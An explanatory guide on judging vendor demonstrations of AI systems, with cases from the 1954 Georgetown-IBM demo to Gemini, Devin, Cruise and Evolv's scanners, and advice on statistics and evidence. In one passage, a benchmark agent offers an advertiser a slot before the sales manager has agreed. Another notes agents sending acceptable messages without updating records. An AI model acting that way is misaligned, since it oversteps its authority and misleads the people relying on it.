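# How buyers and regulators can check vendor demonstrations of AI systems

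## What can a demonstration prove, and what does it leave open?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems, here called vendors, usually demonstrate them before anyone signs a contract. The buyer is the hospital, ministry or firm that would pay for the system and bear the consequences of using it. The regulator is the public body that decides whether the system may go on sale, or that acts when a vendor misdescribes it. In a demonstration, the vendor shows the system at work and controls at least one of three things: the inputs, the conditions or the choice of what the audience sees. Vendors use demonstrations to support capability claims, which are statements about what a system can do, such as translate Russian or find tumours on X-rays.

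A demonstration can mislead without any deceit on the vendor's part. Much depends on what sort of claim the audience takes it to support.

### Two kinds of claim

If a vendor claims only that a system can do a task at least once, one honest demonstration proves the claim. For example, if a program translates a sentence correctly in front of witnesses, and nobody stored the answer beforehand, it can translate that sentence.

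Other claims are about how often a system succeeds at a task under stated conditions, for example that it handles 95% of a hotel's booking changes correctly when guests write in their own words. A single successful demonstration cannot prove such a claim, because it is compatible with any success rate above zero. The evidence is even weaker if the vendor chose which run to show. A system that succeeds on one attempt in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so a vendor who records ten attempts will usually have a success to show.

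Researchers who test AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by operating software, now often report both the share of tasks an agent solves at least once and the share it solves on every attempt, and the gap is large. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% on all 20 attempts; its average single-attempt score was 51.70%. Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt score, 66.50%, and solved 47.53% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Agents that operate a computer through its screen show the same pattern. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a strong agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% on all ten.

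Even the newest models complete many tasks in some runs but not in all of them. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated workplaces for a day at a time. The best agent, Astra 6.2, solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs and 50.0% in all three. In one task, the agent played a television programming director whose schedule change displaced an advertiser's show. It did everything right in one run, but in the other two it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. A vendor who showed only the successful run would be showing a real success, but buyers would not learn about the two failures.

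Astra 6.2 solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 32% of them three times in a row, but Barres and colleagues observed 50%. The agent therefore solves some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. A vendor who has spent time with its own product knows which tasks are reliable and can demonstrate them live, as often as anyone asks, without any trickery.

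The audience may also miss a failure. Many of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues recorded ended cleanly, after valid changes to the database, and an agent can write the customer an acceptable message without updating the underlying record. When Barres and colleagues asked five AI models to grade runs without a checklist, four missed more than half of the failures. People watching a half-hour demonstration also lack a checklist unless they bring one.

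Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that reliability is separate from capability. They divide it into four parts, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering: consistent behaviour across runs, stability when conditions change, confidence that matches performance, and limits on the harm a failure does. Their score for consistent outcomes takes the success rate *p* on each task and averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that the system always solves or always fails scores 1, because a buyer can plan around either result. A task that it solves half the time scores 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so a more impressive demonstration is poor evidence of a more dependable product.

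### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration of 1954

An early case shows how easily an audience moves from the first kind of claim to the second. On 7 January 1954, an IBM 701 computer translated Russian into English for reporters at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed the Russian sentences in Latin letters, and the machine printed English within seconds. IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), referred to statements about politics, law, mathematics, chemistry and military affairs, and to "easily readable English".

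Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructed how the demonstration was prepared. Léon Dostert, who ran the languages institute at Georgetown University, and the linguist Paul Garvin chose sixty-odd sentences and gave the system six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items (word stems and endings). Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents, and the rules chose between them based on the neighbouring items. For example, the stem *ugl-* was translated as "angle" before the ending *-a* and as "coal" before *-ya*. Most of the sentences came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT" and "TNT is prepared out of coal". There were no negatives, questions or sentences with more than one clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Garvin also avoided the problem that Russian has no articles by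 choosing sentences whose English versions needed hardly any.

Reporters covering an early demonstration of machine translation preferred the few sentences on general subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins could find only twelve of the demonstration's sentences in the reports of the time, including three that IBM's press release had singled out. The general sentences were also the least representative, because they depended on dictionary entries and codes that the team had written for the demonstration.

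Dostert was open about how small the demonstration was. He called it "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and the newspapers mentioned the 250 words. But he also forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating important areas of several languages, and that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. The demonstration proved that a computer could translate these sentences, which no computer had done before. It left open whether a computer could translate text that nobody had chosen for it, as the forecast assumed.

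Hutchins thinks the 1954 Georgetown machine translation demonstration was not quite rigged. The program ran and produced its output by rule. With a bigger dictionary, it could have handled more chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns, but he sees no such prospect for the general sentences. After receiving a research grant in 1956, the Georgetown group examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

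Twelve years after the demonstration, a committee that advised the US government on language processing reported that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect (ALPAC, *Language and Machines*, 1966). By then the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to edit the output, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. In one study, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee printed sentences from 1954 next to recent output from four systems and remarked that the older sentences read better. It called early results on simple or selected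 text "deceptively encouraging".

Hutchins objects that ALPAC's comparison of the 1954 system with later ones was unfair, because the 1954 system was a showcase for a small sample, while the later systems translated whole articles. He is right, and the same objection applies to other comparisons of this kind. Output on selected sentences is not a fair baseline for output on unselected ones, whether the comparison is meant to praise the technology or criticize it.

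### Why buyers still ask for demonstrations

Demonstrations are inexpensive, and they let staff see things that a table of error rates cannot show, such as how many steps a task takes, whether the screens make sense to them and how the product would fit with the systems they already use. *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* (Joshi and Cushnan, 2020), written for England's National Health Service, tells buyers to find out how smoothly a product works for its users and how much the organisation would have to change to benefit from it. A product can fail on those points even if its test results are excellent.

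Official guides describe a fairly standard routine for vendor demonstrations. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Requesting demonstrations and site visits* advises buyers to name the functions they want to see, invite clinicians as well as managers, and set a scoring system in advance. Its sample timetable gives 30 minutes to features, 20 to integration with other software and 10 to questions. The Maryland Department of Health's *Electronic Health Record (EHR) Demonstration Scenario, Evaluation, and Vendor Questions Toolkit* (2016) adds that every vendor should use the same patient information so that the buyer can compare them. The Massachusetts eHealth Institute's *PHASE III Vendor Evaluation and Selection* (2022) recommends visiting sites where colleagues use the product with live patients.

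Most of this advice developed around ordinary software such as record systems, where a function that works once will usually work again. That assumption doesn't hold for AI systems. Buyers who follow the advice also show vendors the test cases in advance. The Australian Digital Health Agency advises buyers to give vendors their scenarios, and to send the agenda and other documents ideally at least two weeks ahead. *Key Factors to Consider*, a US government advice page, suggests that vendors use the buyer's scenarios to customise what they show. This makes the meeting orderly, but it rules out a held-out test, which needs cases that the vendor has not seen and could not have tuned the system to.

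Buyers also can't count on catching the problem later in the purchase. For *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges*, Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 US state and federal officials. They concluded that agencies rarely consider performance and evaluation during procurement, and that government staff without data science training are less able to judge whether an AI system's results are valid. The sample is small, but most of the interviewees knew the technology well, and less expert offices are unlikely to do better.

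### Stronger forms of evidence

Evidence for a claim about rates comes in several forms, here in rising order of strength:

1. A demonstration shows that the system can do the task at least once, and lets staff see what using it is like.
2. A vendor test report adds a rate over many cases, although the vendor picked the cases and did the counting.
3. A controlled live test adds independence from the vendor's choices, because the buyer supplies unseen cases and scores the output by rules that it set beforehand.
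4. Local validation adds an error rate for the buyer's own population, by running the system on past records for which the buyer knows the right answers.
5. A silent trial adds the mess of current data, by running the system on live cases while hiding its output from the people who make the decisions.
6. A randomised pilot adds a measure of whether the system helps, by giving it to some staff or sites at random and comparing them with the rest.
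7. Monitoring in use adds the effect of time, as patients, working habits and the software itself change after the purchase.

The ranking is rough. A careful vendor report on thousands of cases may be stronger evidence than a sloppy live test on twelve, and monitoring without a comparison group cannot replace a pilot. Joshi and Cushnan similarly recommend that health services first ask the vendor for results on past data that the model has not seen, then test the product on their own historical data, and then run a pilot. They also say that a performance figure means little without a comparator, such as the product it would replace or the staff whose decisions it would support.

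### Reading the numbers

Evidence beyond the demonstration is numerical. Many AI products sort cases into positive and negative (disease or no disease, fraud or no fraud), and four measures describe how well they do it. Suppose a hospital runs such a system, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, on 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease (a prevalence of 1%).

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
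|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system catches | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves alone | 9,405 of 9,900 (95%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of the system's alarms that are right | 90 of 585 (15%) |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that the system ranks a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | Requires the score of every patient |

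The third row surprises most people. The system catches 90 of the 100 sick patients, but 5% of the 9,900 healthy ones also set it off, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. In general, positive predictive value equals

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

so it falls as the condition gets rarer, even if the system performs exactly as well as before.

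Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, hides this. In the example, the system's accuracy is just under 95%, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99%. Joshi and Cushnan warn buyers that accuracy can mislead when negative cases far outnumber positive ones.

Many systems give each case a score between 0 and 1 and raise an alarm above some threshold, so sensitivity and specificity also depend on where that threshold is set. Lowering it catches more true cases but produces more false alarms. A low threshold may suit an early cancer screen, while a later test, where a false alarm can lead to needless treatment, may need a higher one. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it is useful for comparing products. But a hospital has to run the system at one threshold, on its own mix of patients, and it cannot work out from AUC alone how many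 alarms to expect or how many will be false.

A vendor can also choose the mix of patients. If a demonstration used as many sick patients as healthy ones, about 95% of this system's alarms would be right.

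## How have demonstrations hidden failures in the field?

Léon Dostert told reporters in 1954 how small his translation system was, and they still expected too much of it. In the cases below, the audience lacked a fact that would have changed its judgement, and the vendor usually knew it. Systems can also fail in use when nobody has hidden anything, as Epic's sepsis-warning software did in hospitals.

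### Edited videos and chosen runs

On 6 December 2023, Google released a six-minute video of its new AI model, Gemini. A person draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures in front of a camera, and Gemini seems to watch and answer aloud with hardly a pause. In a note under the video, Google said that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the live conversation had never happened. The next day, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the team had taken still frames from the footage and typed the prompts.

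A post on Google's developer blog gave some of the real prompts. In the video, the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game. In the blog post, Gemini received pictures of all three gestures at once, a question about what the person was doing, and a hint that it was a game. Google told its critics that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what people might build with Gemini. The outputs were evidence that Gemini could name a game from three pictures and a hint, but not that it could follow live video without help, as most viewers thought it was doing.

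Cognition, a start-up, launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024 with a series of videos. In one of them, Devin appears to complete a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The programmer Carl Brown went through the footage a month later. He found that Devin never delivered what the client had asked for, which was instructions for running an image-recognition model on a cloud server. He also found that some of the bugs Devin fixed on screen were in files it had written itself.

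Answer.AI, a small research laboratory, then used Devin for a month on work of its own. In January 2025 Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker reported 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 unclear outcomes across 20 tasks. An early task, copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, went well. But when they asked Devin to deploy several applications together on a hosting service, it spent more than a day trying to do something the service did not support. The testers could not find a pattern that would have let them predict which tasks would work.

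Anyone who had recorded Devin's 20 attempts could have made a convincing video from unaltered footage of the three successes. Twenty tasks from one laboratory are too few to establish Devin's success rate, and coding agents have improved a great deal since those attempts.

### People doing the software's work

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors by telling them that AI did the work. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that the software completed effectively none of the purchases on its own, and that workers at a call centre in the Philippines filled in the order forms by hand. If the allegation is right, an investor who tested the app by ordering a pair of shoes would have received them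 without being able to tell whether software or a worker had filled in the form.

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misled investors in two ways. Presto did not disclose that, until September 2022, the systems it had installed ran on another company's speech recognition. When it introduced its own version, it said the product eliminated the need for people to take orders, although the vast majority of orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine.

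Many good products have people checking the output, and this is acceptable if the buyer knows about it. But a restaurant that buys such a system to save labour needs to know if the vendor's workers are doing the work instead. If they are correcting most orders, the vendor may have to raise the price when it stops subsidising this work, and quality may drop at busy times when there are too few workers. Restaurant staff would not see this from the counter, because the workers are elsewhere.

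### What Cruise showed regulators

Regulators also depend on what companies choose to show them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to play the full video without commentary. Poor internet connections disrupted playback in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging, though they knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen footage only up to the first stop. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

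Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise was paying, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, had also omitted the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. Two months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December.

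An official who watches footage over a video call can't tell whether a gap comes from a bad connection or from the footage itself. In this case, the missing seconds showed the only part of the crash that the taxi clearly caused.

### Evolv's two test reports

The weapons scanner company Evolv combined several of these methods, and public records requests later exposed much of the correspondence. Its main product, Express, is a pair of pillars that people walk between at the entrance to a school, stadium or hospital. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Evolv promised that visitors would not have to stop, take off their coats or empty their pockets. Its chief executive at the time, Peter George, said it had signatures for "all the guns, all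 the bombs and all the large tactical knives" (BBC News, *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*). Evolv also advertised labour costs 70% below those of metal detectors.

In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Its March 2022 report gave the scanner 2.84 points out of 3. Evolv presented the report as validation by a "fully independent third party".

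A second report, 52 pages long, stayed private until the university released it by mistake to IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* gives the knife detection rate in that report as 58%. BBC News found that the scanner missed large knives on 42% of 24 walk-throughs, or ten. IPVM puts knife detection at 53%, and the published accounts don't explain the difference. The difference matters little to a buyer, because 24 walk-throughs are too few to measure the rate precisely. The scanner also never detected some of the knives, so any average depends heavily on which knives the testers carried. It did much better on guns, although it missed a micro-compact pistol twice.

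A product that missed four knives in ten scored 2.84 out of 3 because its poor result for knives was averaged with better results. According to IPVM, the private report scored eight kinds of metal weapon separately and gave knives 1.3 out of 3, while the public report gave only the average of the eight, which was 2.7. If that is a simple average, the other seven scored 2.9 on average, so knives lowered the figure by only about 0.2. The overall score diluted the knife result further by including perfect marks for such things as showing a red icon when a tablet lost its connection.

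Evolv also helped write the criteria. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes emails in which Evolv drafted the scoring sheet and delivered the final version a day before the test. The sheet required Express to be "capable of detecting" knives but set no minimum rate, so a scanner that caught one knife in a hundred could meet the requirement. The testers also left out laptops, umbrellas and other large everyday objects, which were already known to cause false alarms in schools.

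A draft contract named Evolv as the sponsor of the test. Two people familiar with the costs told IPVM that the test cost about $20,000, and Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons at a listed $10,000 each. The public report mentioned none of this. The reports went through at least 14 drafts, in which Evolv's staff used tracked changes to strike out the 1.3 score and the finding that "knives were not consistently detected". They also changed "will" to "may" in a statement that umbrellas and similar items will cause false alerts. The public version also omitted the evaluators' recommendation of full transparency towards potential customers.

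NCS4 denies that Evolv edited the report directly. It says it used tracked changes to collect feedback, and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. Evolv says it never asked for changes to scores, but IPVM published a request from Evolv's marketing chief to delete a low score for the scanner's audible alarm. The marketing chief made the request the day before the report was published, and NCS4 kept the score.

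NCS4's more damaging reply to IPVM was that its reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities". Evolv had been telling customers and shareholders that the report validated its product. By NCS4's own account, the event was closer to a demonstration, with outside experts attending and criteria that Evolv had approved.

Evolv defends the secrecy by arguing that a public list of what the scanner misses would guide attackers, and it offers the full report to security professionals who sign a non-disclosure agreement. That is a good reason to withhold the models of knife, but not the overall detection rate, which BBC News reported without naming a single type of knife. The offer also helps only buyers who know that the full report exists. WCNC Charlotte reported that Columbus City Schools confirmed it had not received a copy before buying its scanners. The school district in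 Charlotte, North Carolina, which had spent about $16.5 million with Evolv, could not say when it had learned of the results.

### The missed knife and the federal order

In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Express scanner. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, school officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Taken literally, that would mean stopping about half of unarmed students. Utica removed the scanners, and its superintendent told the school board that the system was not reliable for detecting knives.

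Express has adjustable settings, so a buyer needs to judge its detection rate and false alarm rate at the same setting. A vendor could truthfully quote high detection from a sensitive setting and few false alarms from a less sensitive one, although no customer could have both at once. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to catch more knives. Evolv warned schools that this setting would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff, and it suggested using conveyor belts to carry laptops and similar items around the scanner. Schools that follow this advice end up with something closer to the metal detectors Express was supposed to improve on. The digital rights group EFF estimates that Express costs about five times as much as those detectors.

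The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, after a unanimous vote. It alleged in the first count that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims about how well Express worked. It alleged in the second that Evolv had helped design the test behind the NCS4 report, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored NCS4 luncheons, all without telling customers.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect on 5 December 2024. It covers claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and test results. Evolv may make such claims if it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them, meaning objective tests by qualified people using methods that their profession accepts. The order is therefore narrower than EFF's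 reading of it as a ban on all such claims.

The order also gave schools 60 days to cancel their contracts if they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after more than 45 days of use. Most of these exclusions apply to schools that had already had a chance to see the product working on site. The contracts themselves included no right to cancel, and Holyoak (2024) points out in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that a school that left early would otherwise have owed the fees for the whole term. She supported the complaint but thought that the FTC lacked the power to rewrite contracts in this way.

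Evolv (2024) responded that the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. The first claim is fair, since the FTC brought a case about advertising and did not order the scanners out of schools. The second claim is harder to accept because, according to Ferguson's summary, the complaint alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

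### What the New York subway pilot measured

New York City ran its own pilot of Express in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams predicted that every subway turnstile would eventually be able to detect guns. Two months after the pilot ended, and after repeated requests from reporters, the police released a four-sentence statement. It reported 118 false positives and 12 knives from 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days. It did not mention guns, and City & State (2024) reported that the scanners had found none.

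The police statement also gave a false positive rate of 4.29%, which is 118 divided by 2,749. This is the share of scans that ended in a false alarm, and it sounds modest. An officer standing next to the scanner would care more about the positive predictive value. If the scanner gave an alarm for each of the 12 knives, there were 130 alarms, of which 12 were right:

12 ÷ (12 + 118) = 9.2%.

So about nine alarms in ten sent an officer to search somebody who was carrying no weapon.

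Schools can expect an even lower figure, because weapons are rarer there and the bags are full of metal. For a report discussed below, Cera and Koppelman obtained seven months of records from the schools in Dorchester County, Maryland. The two sets of figures compare as follows.

| | New York subway, 30 days | Dorchester County schools, seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 | 145,460 |
| Alarms | 130 | 33,515 |
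| Weapons found | 12 | 123 |
| Share of scans that set off an alarm | 4.7% | 23% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| Share of weapons detected | Unknown | Unknown |

In Dorchester County, staff dealt with about 272 alarms for each weapon they found. Finding 123 weapons may justify that many alarms, but staff who have checked 271 laptops and binders in a row may not search the next bag carefully.

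Buyers most want to know the scanners' sensitivity, the last row of the table, but nobody can work it out because nobody knows how many weapons came through. The police figures would be the same if riders carried 12 knives past the New York scanners and the machines caught all of them, or if riders carried 48 and the machines caught a quarter. The scanners found no guns, which could mean that they missed guns or that nobody brought one. The pilot was also tiny, with 2,749 scans in total, an average of fewer than five per station per day. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* adds that the statement left out how many riders had refused a search, how long each scan took and how many officers the machines needed. The number of refusals matters because anyone carrying a gun had an obvious reason to refuse.

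Planted test items would have solved the main problem. The police could have sent plain-clothes officers through the scanners at random times, mixed in with ordinary riders and carrying unloaded guns and knives of known types. If 60 passes had produced 36 alarms, the estimated sensitivity would have been 60%. The same days of operation would also have provided the false alarm rate at the same setting, so the city could have seen both errors together. Separate results for each type of weapon would have kept strong results for full-size pistols from hiding weak ones for knives, as they did in the NCS4 report.

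It also helps if the guards do not know which visitors are testers, because guards can fail even when the machine works. In November 2024, a scanner at a school in Pittsburgh flagged a student's gun, but staff failed to confiscate it. By planting items, a buyer can count the machine's misses and the guards' separately.

### Why most schools kept the scanners

The cancellation offer went to 65 school customers, who had 237 scanners between them, about 4% of those Evolv had installed. Evolv (2025) reported that 60 kept their contracts, including four that had bought more scanners since the settlement. The other five cancelled, giving up 24 scanners.

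Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, interviewed security directors about why they kept using Evolv's scanners. An investment fund affiliated with their publisher held Evolv shares at the time, but the reasons are plausible. Express shows guards where on the body a suspicious object is, whereas an ordinary metal detector only beeps, and queues move quickly. Several districts had found guns, and officials felt they had to do something about school shootings. An official in Madera, California, said that Evolv had been open with him about the limits of its lower settings. He also had law enforcement officers walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied with the results, although he gave no detection rate.

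Many districts also believe that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. In Charlotte, the count of guns on campus fell from 31 in the 2021–22 school year to three in part of the following year, after the district replaced random searches with Evolv scanners. Prince William County, Virginia, reported a 72% drop in weapons other than guns. The districts may be right, since a scanner that misses four knives in ten could still deter a student who doesn't know that. But the number of weapons staff find will fall if students bring fewer or if the scanner misses more, and WCNC Charlotte noted that nobody knew how many weapons had entered undetected. The Charlotte district also described 2021–22 as a year with an alarming increase in guns, and counts often fall after an unusually bad year, with or without new scanners.

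Evolv has kept growing since the settlement. In February 2026 it announced that the schools of East Baton Rouge Parish, Louisiana, had tripled their fleet of Evolv scanners, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reported 70 new customers in the second quarter. In November 2026, police charged a student in McKinney, Texas, after an Evolv system detected a gun at the student's high school, according to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026). Finds like this show that the scanner can catch a gun, which few of its critics deny. Even many such finds would not establish the detection rate, for the same reason that the subway pilot could not.

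Evolv now words its claims more carefully. The company replaced "weapons-free zones" with "safer zones" around the end of 2022, and its later school brochure, *A Dignified, Layered Approach to School Security Screening*, says that Express distinguishes "many potential threats" from "many everyday items". That claim is much easier to defend than the old one, but it includes no rate, so a school still has to measure one itself.

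### What buyers and regulators could have asked for

Much of the evidence missing from these demonstrations existed at the time, and some of it was available on request. Which evidence to request depends on how the failure was hidden.

| What the audience could not see | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Editing, as in the Gemini video | The uncut recording, with every input exactly as the system received it and the true response times |
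| Failed attempts, as with Devin | A list of every task attempted, with its outcome, and a run on tasks that the buyer chooses |
| Human labour, as alleged at Nate and found at Presto | The share of cases in which any person intervened, counting the vendor's contractors, with logs to support it |
| Part of an incident, as with Cruise | The original video file and vehicle data up to the final stop, and a signed written account of everything the vehicle did |
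| A tester's ties to the vendor, as with NCS4 | The contract and payments between them, the tester's first draft and the full report |
| Weak results inside an average, as with Evolv's knives | Separate results for each type of case, all at the setting that the buyer will use |
| Missed cases, as in the subway pilot | Planted test items, in numbers that the buyer knows and the operators do not |

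A vendor may have a good reason to refuse some of these requests, such as security or the privacy of other customers. The buyer can then offer to sign a non-disclosure agreement or make the purchase conditional on its own test. The contract can also let the buyer cancel if the system falls short of an agreed rate. The 65 schools got a right to cancel only because the FTC stepped in.

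## Can a buyer rely on what vendors write about their own systems?

Buyers usually read about a product before they see it work. Vendors send brochures, answers to questionnaires and sometimes test reports, and a public agency may narrow its choice based on these alone. These documents are often clear about what a system is for, but much less informative about how often it makes mistakes.

### What 39 vendors disclosed

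The best evidence comes from a form that US local governments wrote to get facts from vendors. The city of San José had found AI companies hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data, as had other agencies. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 and published a set of templates the following March, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. By August 2025, the coalition had more than 850 member agencies.

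One of the templates, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, contains 23 questions that vendors answer in their own words. The questions cover what data the vendor used to test the system, how well it currently performs, when it performs poorly, and whether anyone has studied its accuracy or bias. The coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete and leaves each agency to judge their quality.

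*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two reviewers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale, from minimal to substantive disclosure, and settled disagreements by discussion. The scale came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. The researchers also interviewed 19 people who wrote or used the sheets, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

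In 21 of the 39 sheets, vendors gave no performance results, though 18 of those sheets named a measure, such as accuracy. Vendors who gave results usually described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none of them had used a public dataset, which would have let an agency compare products. Sixteen sheets earned the top score for explaining the system's uses and limits, but none earned it for evaluation.

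Some vendors answered the performance question with business results. One claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". An agency would want to know that, but also how many of the faster reports contained errors.

A missing number doesn't mean the vendor never tested its product, or that the product is bad. The sample is also small and comes from vendors that had joined a transparency project. Vendors that didn't join may well disclose less.

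### Why the numbers are missing

This is partly because the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertising. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Vendors also worry that competitors will read what they write, in the registry or through public records requests, and one described its methods as "our edge". Publishing figures carries legal risk too. Texas, for example, challenged the error rates that the health AI company Pieces Technologies advertised. And many vendors build on another company's model, so they can't describe its training data because they have never seen it.

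These are good reasons for saying little about training data or methods, but weaker reasons for leaving out an error rate. A vendor that builds on someone else's model can still run its own product on 500 cases and count the mistakes, and publishing the count would not reveal how the product works. Vendors probably leave it out because they gain little by including it. An agency that doesn't ask further questions may prefer a vendor that claims "high accuracy" to one that reports an error in every five answers. One city official, who told the researchers "I don't care about the programming", wanted to know how the product would solve the problem, and an error rate would have helped to answer that question.

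Kuehnert and colleagues think the form works best as the start of a conversation. They do not accuse vendors of bad faith or consider the form a failure. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that gave imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them as a "gotcha". Even a vague answer can prompt more specific questions. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who the reviewers are, how many cases they see and how often they overrule the system.

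This is sensible advice for an agency with staff who know what to ask, but the evidence for it comes from interviews with vendors and officials. The researchers did not follow purchases to see whether the later conversations produced the missing figures. They recommend that the coalition not certify products based on the sheets alone, and that agencies add independent audits, pilots or tests of their own.

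### The test report that Ontario did not challenge

A vendor that provides a test report has done more than most of those 39. The buyer still has to act on the report's contents, which the government of Ontario failed to do.

Ontario bought its Document Verification Service from Interac, the company behind Canada's debit card network. To register for online government services, people will take a live video of themselves smiling or moving their face. The software checks that they are real and uses facial recognition to confirm who they are. The province expects to use it later for access to social assistance and health programmes, so a wrongful rejection could delay somebody's benefits.

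Interac gave the ministry in charge two test reports, which the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed. The first report, from November 2022, covered 214 people and described the group as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. The second, from February 2023, covered the part of the software that detects spoofing, such as holding up a photograph of somebody else. It included people aged 18–30 and 51–70, but nobody aged 31–50 or over 70. Ontario's rules require ministries to choose AI systems tested on representative data. The ministry did not challenge either report, and when the auditor finished work in November 2025, the ministry had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after launch.

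Evolv's customers could not see the worst results for its weapons scanner. Ontario's ministry, by contrast, had a written description of the main weakness, and finding it required no technical expertise.

A test on 214 people is too small to reliably detect errors that affect a small group. Even in a perfectly representative sample, a group that makes up 5% of the population would account for only about 11 of the 214. If the software wrongly rejected one person in ten from that group, there would be a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that all 11 passed and the problem went unnoticed.

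The Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had too little evidence to know whether the service was biased. The ministry agreed with the recommendation to validate vendors' results, and said it had since planned a phased launch with tests on diverse users and had given people other ways to get services, such as going in person. The auditor has not verified this reply and will follow up within two years.

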